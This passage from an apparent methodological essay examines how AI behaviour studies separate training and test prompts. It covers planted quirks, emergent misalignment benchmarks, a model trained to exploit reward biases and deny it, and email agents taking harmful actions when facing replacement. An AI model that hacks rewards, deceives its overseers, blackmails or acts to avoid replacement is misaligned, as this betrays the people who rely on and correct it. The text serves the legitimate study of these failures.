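Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to fix some narrow problems, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safety training), by training directly on the kind of prompt that causes them. They treat the honeypots differently because they regard the misbehaviour there as a symptom of a much broader failure.

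This distinction is sound, but it depends on how broad the fault is, which the training score does not show. If the fault is limited to one known trick, a developer can train on examples of it and test on new requests that use it. If the honeypots represent many unlisted situations, training on them makes them a less useful sample of those situations. A separate, broader test helps to tell the two cases apart, because it would reveal few problems in a model whose only fault was blackmail in a few scenarios.

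The earlier objection about familiar tasks also applies to behavioural rules. If most requests to deployed models are about familiar subjects, a score on unfamiliar ones describes a small part of their use. Suppose 90% of requests are about familiar subjects, and the model follows its rule on 95% of these and 35% of the rest. It then follows the rule on 89% of all requests, so a developer who published only the 35% figure would give a misleading picture of everyday use.

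The 89% figure is legitimate, but the 90% it is based on has to come from real requests. A request is not familiar just because its subject appeared in training. In *FineTuneBench*, new wording alone often made a model miss a trained fact. Users choose their own wording and often combine a subject with a task that the training data never paired with it.

Averages over everyday use also don't show where the failures happen. In this example the model breaks its rule in 11% of conversations, and 59% of those failures come from the tenth of requests that are unfamiliar. This hardly matters for a rule about closing questions, but under a rule against blackmail, a rare failure in an unfamiliar situation could matter more than thousands of ordinary successes. The objection is a good reason to publish a usage-weighted score next to the held-out one and to state the share of familiar requests.

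### New prompts from the same collection

Szablewski and colleagues report the rule expression rate under the name "quirk expression rate". They took the validation prompts and the 435 trigger prompts for the test from the same data as the training prompts, and held them out of training.

Memorised answers to whole prompts probably had little effect on these rates. Each training run went through its data only once. The researchers later found duplicates in their source datasets, but estimated that they made up at most 0.5% of the material that carried the planted behaviours. Even if every duplicate had one copy in training and one in the test, only about two of the 435 prompts would be affected, and the error would be at most half a percentage point by the formula r(m − g).

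The design leaves new subjects and new kinds of request largely untested, because test prompts from the same pool have much the same mix of wars, weapons and question types as the training prompts. A model might mention submarines whenever a prompt concerns a war or weapon that appeared in its training prompts, but not in other military conversations. It could still score almost as well as a model that mentions them in any military conversation.

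New subjects are more relevant to some of the three behaviours than to others. The cake models learned eight false facts and are tested on the same eight. Nobody could infer a ninth falsehood from those, so it is more useful to test whether the models use the facts in new conversations, such as a request to plan a birthday party. For the preference for Italian food, an evaluator could hold out whole occasions, such as packed lunches or wedding menus.

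The shared pool also affects the comparison between training methods. Szablewski and colleagues tested how easily various tools could detect a planted behaviour, so they adjusted their models to show it about equally often. Some models had trained on conversations and others on documents such as news articles and advertisements, so every test conversation had a new format for the second group. The adjustment matched the models' rates only on prompts like those in the pool, and the rates could still differ on other prompts. This matching is a reasonable basis for comparing detection tools, but it does not establish that the models learned equally broad rules.

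The models in the main analysis showed the behaviour on an average of 0.14% of the 1,000 general control prompts, and never on more than 1%. The behaviour rarely spread to general conversation, although near-miss prompts, such as questions about deep-sea research or the police, would be a harder test.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) includes a table of what 11 earlier studies of model organisms measured. All 11 reported how often the model showed its target behaviour. The table's other four columns cover factual knowledge, chat ability, and the naturalness of the model's reasoning and internal activity. No column records whether the test subjects were new. The paper defines the rate of target behaviour over prompts drawn from the "trigger distribution", the population of prompts that should set off the behaviour. These prompts can have either familiar or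 new subjects.

Models that show a trained behaviour at similar rates on trigger prompts can still differ greatly on other prompts. Two of Szablewski and colleagues' cake models had similar rates on cake prompts, but in ordinary conversation one answered normally and the other repeated itself. This is evidence of damaged chat ability, not of a narrow rule, but tests on trigger prompts alone would have missed it.

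### Questions that fall inside the training domain

Emergent misalignment is misbehaviour that training in one narrow domain causes outside that domain, so only questions from outside that domain can provide evidence of it. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers recommended violence as a way to get money.

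The original test suite for emergent misalignment has only eight questions. One asks how to make a quick buck, a subject far from the insecure code used for fine-tuning in that study. Later researchers used similar tests on models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, dangerous sports advice or risky financial advice. When a model trained on risky financial advice answers this question by recommending a reckless investment, it is only doing what it was trained to do. If it did so every time and behaved well on the other seven questions, it would still score 12.5% for emergent misalignment.

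Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, use a judge to score each answer for alignment, coherence and whether it belongs to the training domain. They count an answer as emergent misalignment only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside that domain. For example, when a user says they feel bored, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice suggests street racing. This counts, whereas the same suggestion from a model trained on dangerous sports advice might not.

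One experiment tested whether setting a small number of a model's parameters to zero before fine-tuning would prevent misbehaviour from spreading beyond the training domain. On 1,000 prompts from that domain, the altered models gave bad advice about as strongly as unaltered ones, but they misbehaved much less outside it. Without the in-domain measurement, the improvement outside the domain could have been explained by the altered models failing to learn the trained behaviour at all.

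Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, label the questions instead. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 items that cover eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. GPT-5 assigned each item to one of 15 subject domains, and people reviewed all the labels. If D is the training dataset and b is one kind of misbehaviour, the test uses only the items

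E(b, D) = all items x for behaviour b with domain(x) ≠ domain(D)

A model trained on insecure code, for example, is not tested on requests for malware. If fewer than 100 items for a behaviour remain after such exclusions, the researchers drop that behaviour for that dataset. When the training data directly targets one of the eight behaviours, they report that behaviour separately as a check that the training worked. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they trained comparison models on each dataset's prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour.

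Labelling questions and labelling answers catch different errors. EMERGE would remove the quick-buck question for a finance-trained model even if the model suggested a robbery, an answer that Orgad and colleagues would count. A filter on questions would also keep a neutral question about boredom even if the model replied with a reckless investment tip. Domingues and colleagues' definition of emergent misalignment requires both the prompt and the harmful content to lie outside the training domain, so applying both filters would fit it best.

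The larger battery also showed that models with nearly the same rate on the original eight questions could have very different profiles across the eight behaviours. Each model comes from a single training run, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

### How far a test prompt is from the training data

Domain labels treat a prompt as either inside or outside, but unfamiliarity is a matter of degree. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured it with the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Let h(x) be that activity at the end of prompt x, written as a list of numbers, and let c be its average over the training prompts. The distance of x from the training data is

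d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), c)

where cos is the cosine similarity described earlier. They took 822 real user prompts, sorted them by distance into groups of up to 20, and compared each group's average distance with how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the harm always fell as the distance grew. For the models before fine-tuning it was only −0.07.

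Averaging over groups makes the relationship look tighter than it would for single prompts. The researchers also reported the layer of each model that gave the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same trend. For the three datasets of bad advice, distance may not be the whole explanation, because open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to those datasets and also leave more room for a harmful answer. This objection does not apply to the insecure code, where open-endedness had no such relationship with distance.

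The form of the training examples also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Models trained on the code versions showed 52.5% less misalignment on average than those trained on the advice versions.

The test questions resemble requests for advice much more than programming tasks. When models trained on two datasets get different scores on the same questions, the difference may reflect how harmful each dataset's content is or how closely its format resembles the test. A held-out rate also depends on which prompts the evaluator picked. Prompts closer to the training data could give a much higher rate for the same model, so researchers should report rates at several distances from that data.

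### Held-out domains and topics

A change of domain can show which of several possible rules a model has learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on different synthetic documents, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things.

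The trained preferences fit both explanations, so separating the two models required questions about unseen items from other domains rather than the same cheeses. The first model favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Test items must be absent from the documents as well as the conversations. If a document praised cheap furniture, for example, the model could have learned the answer to a furniture question from it.

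The same researchers also trained two Qwen models on documents and single-turn conversations, then tested them as company email agents that discovered they might be replaced. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. The setting was new because the training conversations involved no long tasks or tools, but the documents had discussed self-preservation and how fear of termination can distort judgement. This experiment therefore belongs to the group in the earlier table where only the frame is new.

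In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a language model review its own answers and report misconduct. They tested it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward system and to deny doing so. The add-on's training data originally covered 11 topics. In one version, they held out the four most closely related to the test, including reward hacking and sycophancy, because training on similar material would have inflated the accuracy.

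Accuracy was 96.0% both with all 11 topics and with the remaining seven, but this doesn't establish that the exclusion had no effect. The 11-topic version trained on answers from an ordinary model, while the seven-topic version trained on answers from the model under test, and these more relevant answers may have made up for the missing topics. With another design of the add-on, the seven-topic version caught more of the bad answers (96.6% against 78.0%) but correctly cleared fewer of the good ones (78.0% against 91.5%), so the two kinds of training data were not interchangeable. Training on seven topics with the ordinary model's answers would isolate the effect of the exclusion.

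The 96.0% from the seven-topic version is still an impressive result on held-out topics. It may be slightly too high, though, because Dietz and colleagues tried two to four wordings of the review instruction for each version and reported the best result.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* combines a test close to the training data with several more distant ones. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated conversations that call for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, in one of 12 domains, such as health or law. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared that model with one given the same amount of ordinary training.

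The model's score on the researchers' own held-out conversations rose from 0.406 to 0.607. These conversations test seven of the 15 traits in the training data, so the paper's phrase "held-out beneficial traits" refers to new conversations about trained traits. The researchers correctly call this an IID test, meaning that the training and test conversations come from the same distribution. The gain shows that the model learned what the dataset rewards.

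Evidence of broader generalisation comes from 53 evaluations built independently of the dataset. The trained model did better than the comparison model on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

The clearest way to separate training prompts from test prompts is by domain. In one experiment, all the added conversations were about health, and the model improved on 17 evaluations outside health. In another, the researchers left every conversation about health and science out of the added 5% of the data, and the model still improved across ten health and mental-health evaluations. The model may have seen health in its ordinary data, but the comparison model had the same ordinary data, so prior exposure to health cannot by itself explain the difference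 between them.

Dividing by domain is the right way to test whether a trait carries over to new situations. A trait corresponds to a rule, and a domain to a group of subjects. To test the separate question of whether training one trait also improves others, Jagadeesh and colleagues could train on eight of the traits and evaluate on the other seven.

### What common practice can show

A survey of published studies can establish what each score means, but not how large the error would be under a weaker division. Estimating that error requires otherwise comparable scores on seen and unseen subjects, which few behavioural studies report. Several of the studies above measure both familiar and unfamiliar material, but on different scales, so subtracting one score from the other does not give the gap between seen and unseen material. Orgad and colleagues score behaviour inside the domain from 0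 to 10 and report the percentage of misaligned answers outside it. OpenAI's researchers compare a score on their own conversations with changes on 53 different tests.

Common practice is weak evidence that a method is adequate. Many researchers may test on prompts from the training pool because these are easy to obtain, regardless of how this affects the score. Published results on held-out domains may also be unusually favourable, since a team has less reason to write a paper about trained behaviour that failed to carry over. *Teaching Claude Why* is valuable partly because it reports that the team's first approach failed.

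For some models, other researchers could measure the gap without new training. Szablewski and colleagues have released their models and training data, and Wang and colleagues have already run other tests on some of those models. Researchers could sort the 435 military prompts by whether the training data contains a prompt on the same war, weapon or event, then compare the rates in the two groups. If a third of the prompts had new subjects and the overall rate was about 75%, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine percentage points, or somewhat more if several prompts share a subject. That would be precise enough to detect a gap as large as the one Berko found in children, but not a small one.
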